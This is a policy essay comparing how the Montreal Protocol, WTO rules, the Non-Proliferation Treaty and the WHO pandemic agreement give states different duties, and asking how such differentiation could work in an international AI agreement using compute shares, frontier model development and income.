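The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, at first mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. It gives developing countries more time to comply instead of exempting them. The treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* allowed a developing country to delay its controls by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. The parties agreed on a list of developing countries and then applied the threshold to the figures each country reported.

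Suppose a developing country had 50 million people and used 6,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, or 0.12 kilograms per person. Under the Montreal Protocol, it qualified for later deadlines because it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person, and it could increase its use to 15,000 tonnes before reaching that threshold. If it averaged 10,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1997, that average became its limit in 1999. It then had to cut its use to 5,000 tonnes by 2005 and 1,500 by 2007, and stop in 2010. Developed countries had brought their own deadline forward by four years, to 1996.

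The threshold did not move countries into the stricter group as they grew richer. South Korea and Singapore still count as developing countries under the protocol. Keeping that status mattered less than it did under the climate annexes, because developing countries still had to give up CFCs in 2010.

The delay was not enough to persuade China and India to join. With almost 2 billion people between them, they could have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year without crossing the threshold, more than half of world consumption in 1986. But both stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Article 10, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, in addition to other aid. The parties decide which kinds of cost qualify, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator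 factory to a new coolant. Developing countries have the same voting power in the fund as industrial ones, which *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls an "almost revolutionary precedent".

The protocol also makes developing countries' performance depend on money and technology, much as the climate convention does. Unlike the convention, it has a procedure for developing countries that cannot comply because support has fallen short. Such a country may notify the secretariat, and the parties must consider its case at their next meeting. Until then, they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it.

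Countries outside the protocol faced trade restrictions. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A country with no CFC industry of its own risked losing its supply if it stayed out. Duncan Brack, who studied these measures, notes that a non-member could escape them by showing that it met the protocol's limits. The measures were meant to draw countries in and to stop production from moving to non-members. The negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

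Cullet argues that developing countries would not have joined without differential treatment. That is probably right, but the trade restrictions and the fund were introduced at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The protocol now has 198 parties, and they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

Some of the difficulties came from countries in the stricter group. Russia missed the 1996 deadline as its economy collapsed. Because it counted as a developed country, it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, and other donors had to pay to close its CFC factories. Reported figures can also be wrong. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties were still discussing a gap between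 reported emissions of HFC-23, the waste gas that once earned carbon credits, and the amount scientists measure in the air.

### Four timetables at Kigali

The chemicals that replaced CFCs included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to cut HFCs as well, and split both the developed and the developing groups in two.

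| Group | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states | 2020 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The last group includes Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world, and Pakistan, one of the poorer ones. Both are hot and need a lot of air conditioning. The parties could make this distinction because it applied to only one family of chemicals, so they did not have to settle who was "developing" in general.

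By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and almost all had met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The first target for most developing countries was a freeze, so they have had to do fairly little to comply so far.

The parties have found it harder to agree on money. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel estimated developing countries' needs for 2027 to 2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. That is a little over half of the lowest estimate, although the secretariat describes the package as adequate.

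Ozone was an easier problem than climate change in several ways. Few chemical companies made CFCs, and few industries used them. Some governments had begun to act before there was a treaty. The OECD records that the United States banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978. Substitutes arrived quickly, and the large producers expected to sell them. Replacing the coolant in a refrigerator was also a much smaller change than rebuilding power stations, transport and heavy industry to give up fossil fuels. Helping poorer countries therefore cost less. The fund has spent a few billion dollars in more than three decades, much less than the climate finance developed countries now report for a single year.

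The Montreal design might therefore have done much less for the climate. A fund that pays all agreed extra costs is affordable when those costs are low, and a ban on trade with outsiders works when members can do without that trade. Few countries could have stopped trading with the United States in 1997. A fixed delay, however, does not depend on which gases a treaty controls. Negotiators at Kyoto could have given developing countries later deadlines, but the Berlin Mandate had ruled out new commitments for them.

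### Trade: developing by declaration

World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements contain about 150 provisions for "special and differential treatment", according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*. These provisions give developing countries longer deadlines, lighter commitments and technical help. No WTO agreement defines a developing country, so members declare themselves to be one, as Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, written for the Swedish trade board. Only the least developed countries form a defined category, which the WTO takes from the United Nations.

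A country that declares itself developing does not always get every benefit of that status. World Trade Organization rules on agriculture let a developed country give farmers trade-distorting subsidies worth up to 5 per cent of the value of a crop, and a developing country up to 10 per cent. When China joined in 2001, the existing members insisted on a compromise of 8.5 per cent, while India is allowed the full 10. New members need the consent of existing ones, which can bargain over the newcomer's status before agreeing. Founding members such as South Korea and Brazil did not have to make such a deal.

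In 2019 the United States proposed ending special treatment in future talks for any country that belonged to the OECD or the G20, that the World Bank classed as high-income, or that accounted for at least half a per cent of world trade in goods. The proposal needed consensus and did not get it. American pressure on individual governments achieved more, and Brazil, Singapore and South Korea all said that year that they would not claim special treatment in future negotiations.

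China followed in September 2025, after months of tariff disputes with the United States. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Premier Li Qiang had announced that China would seek no new special treatment in current or future WTO talks, though a vice-minister of commerce stressed that it remained a developing country. The United States had argued that the WTO could not reform until China and other large economies gave up special treatment, according to TVB's *China says it will no longer seek SDT benefits* (2025). China kept the special treatment it already had, including its 8.5 per cent. Lenk expects the announcement to matter in future agreements, where China can no longer ask for easier terms.

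In its WTO pledge, China gave up a practical benefit of developing-country status but kept the label. It has resisted a similar change in climate finance. China gave up little at the WTO, partly because it had already accepted stricter terms than most developing countries and because nobody asked it to pay other members.

Time limits at the WTO have proved easy to extend. Developed countries had to apply its agreement on patents and copyright, known as TRIPS, by 1996, developing countries by 2000 and the least developed countries by 2006. Cullet notes that members later gave the least developed countries until 2013 and then until 2021. Members have since extended the deadline to 2034, which lengthens the delay from ten years to 38. Cullet takes the extensions as a sign that these countries have little to gain from the agreement. If so, the original deadline reflected the wishes of richer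 members more than the abilities of poorer ones.

### Duties that wait for assistance

Members designed the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in 2017, to avoid deadlines of that kind. It requires customs offices to publish their rules, release goods quickly and cut paperwork. Every member ends up with broadly the same duties, but each developing country sorts the measures into three categories for itself:

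- Category A covers what it will do as soon as the agreement applies to it, or within a year for the least developed countries.
- Category B covers what it will do after a delay, by a date it gives.
- Category C covers what it can do only after a delay and with outside help.

A poor country might place the publication of its customs fees in category A and a single online portal for all trade documents in category C, telling other members that it needs software and training for the portal. It must then report which donor has agreed to help and set a final date. If the help does not arrive, it may ask for more time, and if it still lacks the capacity, a group of experts examines the case. A state need not carry out a category B or C measure until it has the capacity to do so.

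The Trade Facilitation Agreement links duties to support for each measure in each country, with a donor and a date, whereas in climate negotiations two blocs argue about that link in general terms. Large developing countries also had little reason to overstate their needs. China delayed only a handful of measures and asked for no assistance, since faster customs helped its own exporters. The same freedom could lead countries to place many more measures in category C when a duty is costly and mostly benefits other countries, as is often the case with cutting emissions.

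### Nuclear weapons: two permanent classes

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (in place of the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India first tested a device in 1974, so it would have to give up its weapons to join. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five could block.

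Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm that they comply. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to exchange equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Non-nuclear states must therefore show immediately that they have no weapons, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only have to negotiate, with no deadline.

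The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, in exchange for new disarmament principles and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The non-nuclear states gave up their best means of pressure, the possibility that the treaty would end.

The states without nuclear weapons complain that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the agreement. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow. But the last of those agreements to limit long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and China is enlarging its arsenal. More than 70 states have joined a separate 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but none of them has such weapons.

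Many developing countries also object to controls on the technology that Article IV promised them. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, so the main exporting countries have restricted sales since the 1970s. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had nuclear weapons and had never signed the NPT. India could then buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty, so members could fairly ask what they had gained by joining.

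The treaty has a good record on its central aim. American officials in the early 1960s feared that some 20 states might have nuclear weapons within a couple of decades, but only nine have them today. Four of the nine are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined in 1991. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while members, and the IAEA's board has found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, since American security guarantees also gave Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build their own weapons.

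In May 2026, the latest review of the treaty ended without an agreed document because of a dispute over Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. In Iran's view, two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, had bombed a member that had no nuclear weapons. Western governments answered that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

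The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each time the deadlock was over a single regional issue. On that view, the treaty's basic bargain is stronger than the failed conferences suggest, and delegates did express general support for the treaty. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that members remain divided over all three parts of the bargain: disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

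### Limits for those with the technology, or those without it

Climate rules exempt less capable states from limits or give them lighter ones. The nuclear treaty puts its strictest limits on states without the technology, while those that have it may keep it. (More exactly, the limits fall on states without the weapon. Germany and Japan could have built one long ago, and they accept the same restrictions as Malawi.)

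The treaties differ because they address different kinds of harm. Climate change depends on total emissions, so exempting a poor country that emits little for a time adds little to the danger. A small nuclear arsenal can destroy several cities and may lead a neighbour to build its own. A single exempt state, even a poor one, could therefore defeat the purpose of the NPT.

The two treaties also give states opposite incentives. Under the climate convention, a country gained by staying out of the group with stricter duties. A state in the NPT's stricter group might gain by leaving it, so the treaty needs inspectors to stop it from doing so secretly. A graduation rule might have helped the climate regime, but in the NPT it would reward a state for building a bomb.

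The nuclear arrangement is also much harder to defend as fair, because none of the three usual grounds for unequal duties supports it. The five nuclear-weapon states created the danger, had the most resources, and are not especially vulnerable compared with states that have no weapons to deter an attack. Non-nuclear states accepted the arrangement because they feared their neighbours' weapons and because the treaty promised to end the inequality eventually. The longer disarmament takes, the more the arrangement looks like a privilege for the states that got the weapons first. An agreement on AI could place the heavier duties on the states that already have the technology or on those that might acquire it, depending on which group was its main concern.

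### Pandemics: vaccines in exchange for samples

The World Health Organization began negotiating a pandemic agreement after rich countries had bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. The agreement's first full draft, in February 2023, listed "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a guiding principle. States with more resources relevant to pandemics, such as vaccine factories, would bear more responsibility for preventing and responding to them. Many developing countries supported the principle, but developed countries argued that it belonged to environmental law.

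That objection was partly reasonable, since no group of countries had caused pandemics as the industrialised countries had caused most early emissions. But the draft based the extra responsibility on capability, which those same countries accept in climate law as a reason for giving states different duties. They probably also feared that the term would bring in the rest of the climate dispute, including who must pay. Negotiators dropped the term during 2024. According to the WHO, the agreement that governments adopted on 20 May 2025 names equity as a principle and notes in its preamble that countries differ in development and capacity. It does not divide them into groups.

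The agreement deals with inequality mainly through an exchange of virus samples for vaccines. Vaccine makers need samples of a new virus, or its genetic sequence, and outbreaks often begin in countries with no vaccine industry. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. Under the new system, countries would share samples and sequences quickly. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their output available to the WHO, at least half of it free.

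Governments left the details to an annex, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models. The African countries want each country to keep control of its samples and raw data and give access through a network of national and regional institutions. Users would have binding obligations from the start. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different conditions for different users. Both models include binding contracts. The European Union and other industrialised countries worry that obligations on every researcher, even at the earliest stage, would slow research and drive companies to get data elsewhere.

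In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the negotiators, James Love (2026) argues that samples give developing countries little leverage. A virus crosses borders, so a company can often get it from another source, and it is hard to prove which sequence went into a vaccine. Love would impose the duty to share when a government authorises a vaccine for sale, because a manufacturer cannot avoid that step. This would be easier to enforce, but poorer countries can withhold samples on their own, whereas this duty would depend on rich countries, which have the most valuable markets, imposing it on their own companies.

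Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that talks in September 2026 produced no consensus, although delegations saw their positions converging. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes described considerable progress on both access and benefit-sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the negotiations in 2025. The agreement does not yet bind anyone, because countries cannot sign it until the annex is complete.

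## Which states would owe more in an AI agreement?

An AI agreement would start from a more unequal position than the climate convention did. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning large data centres full of specialised chips. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China and the remaining 18 per cent to the rest of the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic chip production figures.

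Frontier models come from even fewer places. The United States and China now account for nearly all the compute used to train them, according to Poleg, a writer who charts data from Epoch AI. US models drew about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6 per cent, according to RAND figures cited in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026).

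A list based on control of chips would have Taiwan and the Netherlands near the top, though neither has an AI company as large as the leading American or Chinese ones. The world's AI compute equals that of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide more than 60 per cent of it, but the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced ones. Taiwan, however, is not a UN member and could not sign a UN treaty.

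States without a frontier company can get fairly close to the frontier by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run them. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Published estimates of how far these trail the best closed models have ranged from about three months to about a year, depending on the date and the tests. A government with a modest data centre can therefore run a model roughly as capable as those the leading companies had last year, although it could not have built one itself.

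### China's two positions

China calls itself a developing country and negotiates alongside the G77. It is second in the world in frontier AI, but far behind the United States in resources. The United States has about seven times as much compute and, since China has four times as many people, about thirty times as much per person. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though such figures leave out Chinese state money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

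China will probably not close the gap in chips soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

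All figures for China's compute are uncertain, partly because some of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025, or roughly 2 to 9 per cent of the world total. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries' data centres, and a count by location assigns that compute to the host country. Epoch AI's separate count of large chip clusters in May 2025 put China's share at 15 per cent.

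China has a case for being treated as either a developed or a developing country. Its compute per person resembles a developing country's, but it is also one of only two states whose companies could release a dangerous new model. A duty to test models before release should depend on what the models can do, whatever the country's income, but a duty to pay for other countries' access could reasonably depend on wealth. China has a much stronger claim to lighter terms on payment than on testing.

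### Six countries under three measures

The table compares six countries. Income is GDP per person in 2024 at market exchange rates, rounded.

| Country | AI compute hosted | Frontier models made | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of the world total | Most | $86,000 |
| China | About 10% | Most of the rest | $13,000 |
| United Kingdom | Small share | None by a British-owned company | $53,000 |
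| United Arab Emirates | Small but growing share | None | $50,000 |
| India | Small share | None | $2,700 |
| Kenya | Almost none | None | $2,200 |

Suppose negotiators gave heavier duties to any country that hosted more than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, made frontier models, or had an income above $14,000 per person, close to the World Bank's threshold for high-income countries. The next table applies each test separately and adds the climate convention's lists for comparison.

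| Test | Heavier duties | Lighter duties |
|---|---|---|
| Compute hosted | United States, China | United Kingdom, UAE, India, Kenya |
| Frontier models made | United States, China | United Kingdom, UAE, India, Kenya |
| Income per person | United States, United Kingdom, UAE | China, India, Kenya |
| Climate lists of 1992 | United States, United Kingdom | China, UAE, India, Kenya |

The United States always has heavier duties, and India and Kenya always have lighter ones. China, Britain and the Emirates change groups depending on how the groups are drawn. Reusing the climate lists would be the worst choice for an agreement about safety, because it would bind Britain but exempt China, the only country besides the United States that makes a significant number of frontier models.

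The compute test also depends on the unit. The Emirates have only about 11 million people, so they would overtake China per person with less than 0.1 per cent of the world's compute. Counting data centres would put Britain ahead of China, although many of those buildings store files or run websites and contain few AI chips. Britain has 602, more than any country except the United States, according to Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Has 602 Data Centres*, while Cai and Guan put China's total at about 369. Illingworth also finds that neither Britain nor India, which has 348 data centres, owns any of the 100 most used consumer AI tools.

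Britain's entry under frontier models is arguable too. Google DeepMind helps build some of the world's best models and has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the positions a country holds through firms based there from those it holds through activity on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam's firms hold one position, while its territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection proves that a government controls the activity.

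*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location also doesn't show who uses it, because customers can rent many of these machines remotely. The Emirates' largest AI data centres run on American chips that Washington licensed, and American companies are among the main customers. If an agreement sorted states by the compute they host, the Emirates would be responsible for models that foreign companies train there. That might make sense for inspections, since only the host can allow them on its territory, but it would be a poor way to decide who pays.

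### How Washington sorted the world

The United States has already divided nearly every country into groups for AI. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set three tiers for exports of advanced chips:

- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries, including India, the Emirates and Kenya, faced a national limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that met American security standards.
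- About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none.

The tiers reflected how much Washington trusted each government and how likely it thought chips were to reach China. They did not account for need, so India and Kenya had the same limit even though India has about 25 times as many people. The tiers also split the European Union's single market, with Poland and Portugal in the middle tier and Germany and Spain in the top one.

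Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) in the South Korean outlet inews24. In the meantime, the administration relied on older export controls and on deals with individual governments, notably in the Gulf.

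The repeal was part of a new rule, issued on 16 November 2026 as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. The rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes how the rule also covers remote use. Older controls applied to shipments of physical chips, so a Chinese company could legally rent a chip in Johor that it could not import to Shanghai.

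According to 박, the new terms require an overseas data centre to have an American licence for its chips if it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another embargoed country. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 chips, far too few to train a frontier model. Indirect supply through a third party also counts, but some commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act first and consider comments afterwards.

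These tiers and licences differ greatly from CBDR because one government wrote them, the countries concerned had no vote, and the limits fell on states without the technology, as they do in the nuclear treaty. An AI agreement would still have to work alongside such controls. A treaty could give Malaysia lighter duties as a developing country while American law subjected it to stricter controls than Britain, and the American controls would matter more for Malaysia's data centres.

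### Proposals to apply CBDR to AI

The most detailed proposal is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work, with contributors from universities abroad and Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. They recommend sharing responsibility according to each country's "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation", and name CBDR and the WTO's special treatment as precedents.

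They object that developing countries bear the cost of complying with AI rules they had little part in writing. According to a UN count they cite, only seven countries belonged to all seven of the major AI governance initiatives it covered, and 118 belonged to none. Their scheme would require "technologically leading developers" to assess and govern the risks of frontier models, and would give "affected parties" a right to supervise them. That right has no close equivalent in the climate lists, which exempted poorer countries from duties but gave them little say over how richer countries met theirs.

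Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their colleagues do not say how to combine the three criteria, which conflict for some countries. China has great technological capacity and a growing body of AI law but a middling income, while the Emirates are rich and make no frontier models. The two precedents also differ on who decides a country's status. "Developers" could mean companies or the states that host them. The proposal offers a principle but no formula, so negotiators would still have to choose one, which the drafters of 1992 avoided doing.

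The same document argues that because AI capabilities move across borders, a gap in one country's regulation could endanger the whole world, which is hard to reconcile with lighter duties. It calls this the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. If this is right, a poor country could safely have lighter duties to report or to pay, but could not safely let companies train dangerous models without controls.

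Civil society groups in developing countries have argued for CBDR on different grounds. In July 2026, before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published five demands in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). The demands are to apply CBDR to international cooperation on AI, end "AI extractivism", hold companies to account, share the gains from data more fairly and invest in public compute. The networks argue that workers in poorer countries label training data for low pay and that communities there supply minerals, land, energy and water, while the profits go elsewhere. Lean reports that they want global commitments to support "locally-led AI infrastructures and models in the South".

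This resembles the contribution argument in climate politics, except that Agarwal and Narain wanted rich countries to answer for their emissions, whereas the networks want them to answer for what they took from poorer countries. That is a reasonable basis for claiming a share of the gains. It is a much weaker basis for deciding who should test models or stop a risky training run, since a country that has exploited nobody could still host a careless laboratory.

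China's status is also a problem for the networks. They blame "US and Chinese transnational corporations", which they say control over 90 per cent of AI data centre capacity, but their version of CBDR distinguishes developed countries from developing ones. If China counted as developing, it would be entitled to support even though the networks blame its corporations.

Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, doubt that the developing countries form one group at all. They score countries on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulation, then combine the results with what each government mainly wants from AI. This gives four types of Global South state:

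- Most African Union members put development first.
- The ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia try to balance competing outside rules.
- India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to shape rules and technology for themselves.
- Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly rely on regional bodies and on templates from organisations such as UNESCO.

India and the Emirates share a type, although incomes in the Emirates are almost twenty times as high. The types describe how governments behave, so they would not work for assigning duties, but they suggest which alliances are likely. Cai and Guan expect developing countries to cooperate on particular subjects, such as affordable compute and data in local languages, rather than form a third bloc beside the United States and China. They also list China with the United States and the European Union as powers to which the Global South has to adapt.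 This is striking from scholars at a Chinese university, because their government says China belongs to the developing world.

### Exemptions and havens

Exempting most countries would at first weaken an AI agreement only slightly. Exempting Kenya from a duty to test frontier models, for example, would make no practical difference, because Kenya has no such models. An agreement that bound only the United States and China would cover about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute and nearly all frontier training. The Kyoto targets never covered as large a share of emissions.

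The exemption could do harm if it attracted companies. If an agreement required firms in listed countries to give outside experts three months to test each new frontier model, a company that wanted to avoid the delay could rent 100,000 chips in an exempt country, train the model there and sell it worldwide over the internet. Emissions leakage usually cancels only part of a climate policy's benefit, but a single reckless training run would be just as dangerous if it moved to an exempt country.

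Companies already do this to some extent. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, notes that technology firms tend to look for permissive jurisdictions. The clearest case is Chinese firms' use of data centres in Southeast Asia, and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the November rule as an attempt to close this loophole. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of about $3 billion that is consistent with smuggling. In both cases companies were avoiding export controls. No firm is known to have moved a frontier training run to escape safety rules, though the method would be the same.

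But a haven would need many chips, and the United States and its allies control the supply. A data centre large enough for frontier training takes a year or more to build and uses as much electricity as a city, so other governments would probably notice it. They could refuse to sell chips to an exempt country that had no controls, or bar untested models from their markets, as the Montreal Protocol's members refused to trade in CFCs with outsiders. Neither measure works well against an open-weight model, which anyone can download once a company has published it.

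### Why history counts for less

Carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 still warms the planet, whereas most old AI models do no lasting harm and companies retire them within a few years. Stanford HAI finds that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the compute in existence at any time is less than a year old, so a measure of cumulative compute would mostly reflect the previous year's growth. Negotiators could avoid the argument over starting dates that has divided climate talks, because counting from 2015 or from 2022 would rank states in nearly the same order.

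Some past actions in AI do have lasting effects. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so a state whose companies released one that later helped criminals would have contributed to a continuing harm. Companies also trained early models on text and images from around the world without paying most of the creators, and they still profit from the lead this gave them. Shue's principle that a party should make up for advantages gained at others' expense could apply here. But the evidence on who lost and how much is far thinner than the record of national emissions, and the claim would support compensation more readily than safety duties.

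Vulnerability is also difficult to apply because it is hard to measure. A country whose hospitals and banks have weak computer security may suffer most from AI-assisted attacks, and one that depends on call centres and outsourced office work, as parts of India and the Philippines do, may lose the most jobs, but there is no agreed measure of either risk. Of the three grounds for unequal duties, capability applies best to AI, because a state can test or stop a frontier model only if it, or a company it can regulate, has one.

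### Companies hold the technology

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chesterman argues that a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government that signed a treaty would promise to control decisions that companies make and that it may not fully understand.

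Companies also produce most greenhouse gas emissions, but to cut them a government has to change the behaviour of millions of firms, drivers and households. To control frontier AI in 2026, the US and Chinese governments would need to supervise perhaps a dozen companies. This concentration makes the companies powerful, but it also makes them easier to supervise. Chesterman grants that states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure, key inputs and the firms themselves.

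Negotiators would still need a rule for deciding which state is responsible for which company. If responsibility depended on where a company has its headquarters, it would fall almost entirely on the United States and China, and a firm could change which state was responsible by moving its registered office. If it depended on where the data centres are, it would extend to hosts such as Malaysia and the Emirates but might not cover the executives who decide on release. Requiring both the headquarters state and the host state to act would close most of the gap, with some duplication. Britain could then have duties for research at Google DeepMind even though the parent company is subject to American law.

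### Lists that would age in months

A list of frontier states could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, it would grow about 39-fold in four years, which is how long Turkey needed to win a partial change in its place on the climate lists.

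A numerical threshold would automatically update which countries owed heavier duties, but negotiators would have to choose between a fixed amount of compute and a share of the world total, and both have faults. Suppose the duties applied to any country that bought more than a fixed amount of compute in a year, and one country now bought a tenth of that. If it kept its share of a market growing 2.5-fold a year, it would cross the threshold in two and a half years without gaining on other countries. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more countries that were far from the frontier. If the threshold were instead a share of world compute, say 5 per cent, and the same country's constant share was below that, it would stay exempt indefinitely, even though within five years it would be buying about a hundred times as much compute as today.

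Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. According to Stanford HAI, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its developers selected the training data more carefully. A threshold based on chips would miss a small, efficient model with dangerous abilities. A threshold based on what models can do would avoid this, but someone would have to test the models first, and states without experts would depend on states that have them.

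### What states without frontier AI can do

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) gives four reasons why countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether the world avoids a catastrophe caused by AI. It argues against assuming that less capable states hardly matter, an impression that sorting states by capability can create. It opens with a warning by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology".

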